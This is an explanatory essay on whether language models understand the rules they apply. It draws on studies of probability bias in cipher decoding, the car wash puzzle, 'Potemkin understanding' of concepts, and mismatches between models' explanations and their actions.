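McCoy and colleagues mainly used rot-13, a code that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet and that people use online to hide spoilers. The same steps decode any message. The team took 100 ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable version of each by replacing some words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and an even less probable one by shuffling the words of that version ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?").

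When GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in code, it got 51% of the ordinary ones right but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the coded texts were about equally improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53% as the right answer became less probable.

Bayes' theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose the coded word stands for "owl", and the model has to choose between "owl" and "own":

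$$\frac{P(\text{own} \mid \text{code})}{P(\text{owl} \mid \text{code})} = \frac{P(\text{code} \mid \text{own})}{P(\text{code} \mid \text{owl})} \times \frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{owl})}$$

A perfect decoder would give the code a probability of zero under "own", and nothing else would matter. Say that the model is imperfect and the letters favour "owl" by only 50 to 1. After "a bridge of their", "own" might be 1,000 times as probable as "owl", so "own" wins by 20 to 1. If the model read the letters better, so that they favoured "owl" by 10,000 to 1, "owl" would win by 10 to 1. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their behaviour should resemble it.)

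They tested the prediction by changing one word in each ordinary sentence. Given an encoded version of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". It also changed "otters" to "others" in a sentence about a plan to collaborate with otters. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the likely sentence more often than the correct one.

These decoding errors are the most direct evidence that likelihood affects what models write. In conversation, a likely reply may also be clearer, so it is hard to say how far preferring it is a mistake. A coded message has one right answer, however odd, and the models' errors moved towards probable text, as the researchers had predicted from how models are trained. But a model that misreads the occasional letter will decode ordinary messages better if it also guesses from context, as people do with bad handwriting. Good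 guesses probably raised GPT-4's accuracy on probable messages (51%) and bad ones probably lowered it on improbable messages (13%), so neither figure measures its decoding alone.

GPT-4 was also worse at rare versions of a task than at common ones that were no simpler:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Comparison version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
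| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetically | 80% | In reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending | 82% | Descending | 80% |

The last row is a check on the explanation. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. But it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and the gap nearly disappears for that pair.

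### Does reasoning remove the effect?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The model decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. Both figures were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller. o1 also used more tokens to work through improbable messages. One possible reason for these differences is that the model's working is itself predicted text. Another is that the model may favour a line of reasoning because it ends in a plausible answer.

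Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested several models on similar codes, and only GPT-4o had much success. With a shift of three letters, it decoded every text made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. They attribute this gap to contamination, meaning that the training data contained the coded forms of common words. That may be right, but an imperfect decoder that favours probable text would produce the same gap.

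The models were also asked to write a table showing what each letter becomes, and then to use it. GPT-4o's properly formatted tables were always correct. But with a shift of six, its answers were right for only 10% of the English texts and none of the nonsense ones. It did better when it wrote out the change to each letter as it went, so it seems to have difficulty carrying out the steps without writing them down.

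Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small Gemma and Llama models which shift had produced a string of random letters. Nothing in the string favoured any answer, but each model had its own preferred shifts. This shows a bias in the absence of evidence, but not how often the bias would override evidence or how large these effects are in current flagship assistants.

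A puzzle from 2026 leads models to a similar mistake in everyday language. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports that six of seven open models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. As the researchers increased the distance, these six switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They were choosing by distance, which works for a trip to a coffee shop. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples of the same mistake by Gemini and DeepSeek, and calls it salience bias.

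### Right about the rule, wrong about the case

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), another car wash study, found that in about 10% of failures the model acknowledged that the car needed to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One reply added, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive".

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of mismatch systematically in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades. They begin by explaining why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the misunderstanding.

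More formally, let $f$ be an interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation, and let $F_h$ contain all the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is the smallest set for which

$$f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

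A person who gets all of $S$ right must therefore understand the concept. The same inference holds for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person does might still get all of $S$ right.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

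The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Their failure rates on the three tasks were 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40. On the first task, guessing would get half the judgements right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for chance. The models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to write text in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it said that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers.

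That is a claim about people, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test any people. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that doubling the error rates makes the results look worse. The post accepts that people would probably fail less often than the models, but that is also a guess. Mancoridis and colleagues did check whether a single definition was too easy a keystone. Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well improved its later answers only modestly.

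Their framework also makes no allowance for slips. Any wrong answer means that $f$ differs from $f^*$, so a poet who knows the rhyme scheme but once misses a rhyme would count as having a façade. Their automatic test, in which a model writes a question, answers it and then grades its own answer, has the same problem. In one case, two people's great-grandfathers were brothers, and the model correctly answered that the two were third cousins but then marked this answer wrong. The test counts any such disagreement as a failure to understand, but a person who understands how cousins are related can also make this mistake when checking an answer.

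A more informative test is to ask a model for an example of a concept and then ask it, in a separate conversation, whether the example fits the concept. If we undo the doubling in the scores, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in under 2%, so this kind of incoherence is not built into language models. However, o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o on the automatic test, and nobody seems to have a good explanation.

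### Explanations that don't guide the action

A model can also act well and explain itself badly, or the reverse. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared what models did with the reasons they gave on two technical tasks. The first was choosing settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Much of what determines the compiled code's speed is hidden in the hardware, and the models' choices worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. The second was choosing settings for training a neural network, where measurements show more of what is going wrong. On that task, the explanations were right more often than the choices worked, by 30 percentage points.

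The explanations were coherent in both cases, so someone who read only them couldn't have told which were right. The size of the difference between the tasks is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91 points. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides how much one can observe. People show both patterns too. A cyclist may be unable to explain how to balance, and a football commentator may see exactly what a striker should have done without being able to do it. Chacón Sartori also asks that the action be based on the explanation. A correct definition of a rhyme scheme is better evidence of understanding if it also determines which word comes next.

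### Failures that didn't last

In 2023, GPT-4 could form an acronym from the second letters of words only 3% of the time. A year later, o1 managed it 99.9% of the time. GPT-4's failures therefore didn't show that language models in general can't apply a simple rule in an unfamiliar way. McCoy and colleagues had claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others. Futrell and Mahowald warn against treating a current limitation as a limit in principle, which they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption".

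Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, also give an example of a dubious test. Critics had asked models to suppose that "glart" means both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The two linguists weren't sure of the answer themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had intended, with a sensible caveat about how the verb works. This was a single prompt, so it is weak evidence about the model's general ability, but a question that leaves linguists unsure is a poor test of whether a model knows English.

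A task's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to whether models will fail at it. Musawi and Lu point out that leading models struggled with a shift cipher, yet did very well on benchmarks that need much more complex reasoning. People who can solve those harder problems would normally find the cipher tedious but easy.

A high score on a hard benchmark also doesn't prove that a model understands the subject as a person does. The keystone argument applies to success as well as failure, since a model may reach the answer by a method that no person would use and that fails on problems a person would find easy. Testing for that understanding requires asking easier, more unusual questions about the same material or examining the model's internal workings.

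### Which mistakes count

If a model has grasped a rule, its accuracy shouldn't depend much on features that the rule ignores. Mistakes are evidence against understanding when accuracy falls because the answer or the wording is unfamiliar, even though the steps are the same. The evidence is stronger if the cases are easy, the model could write out its working, and people who can do the familiar version can also do the unfamiliar one. The cipher results meet most of these conditions, but they include no human comparison. They suggest that even o1 mixed decoding with guessing, which is compatible with a partial grasp of the method.

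Models, like people, fail more often as problems need more steps, so this is weak evidence either way. When a model invents someone's birthday, this mainly shows that it lacked the information and that its training rewarded guessing. A consistent mistake, such as always writing 5-8-5 haikus, shows that the model has the wrong idea of a haiku, but also that some idea is guiding what it writes. If a model often contradicts a rule it has just stated, across many examples, that is stronger evidence against understanding.

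How easily a mistake goes away also matters. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in 100 out of 100 trials when it had only a prompt telling it how to reason. With the same prompt inside the long instructions of a real product, it was right in 0 of 20 trials in one version and 6 of 20 in another. The model could evidently work out that the car has to be there, so its wrong answers show that it used this knowledge unreliably rather than that it lacked it. Lin calls it a misconception that language models "do not understand anything", and these results fit Lin's view better than the idea that models understand nothing or everything. A person who knows that a car wash needs a car can also be distracted, but would rarely go from always right to always wrong because of unrelated instructions.
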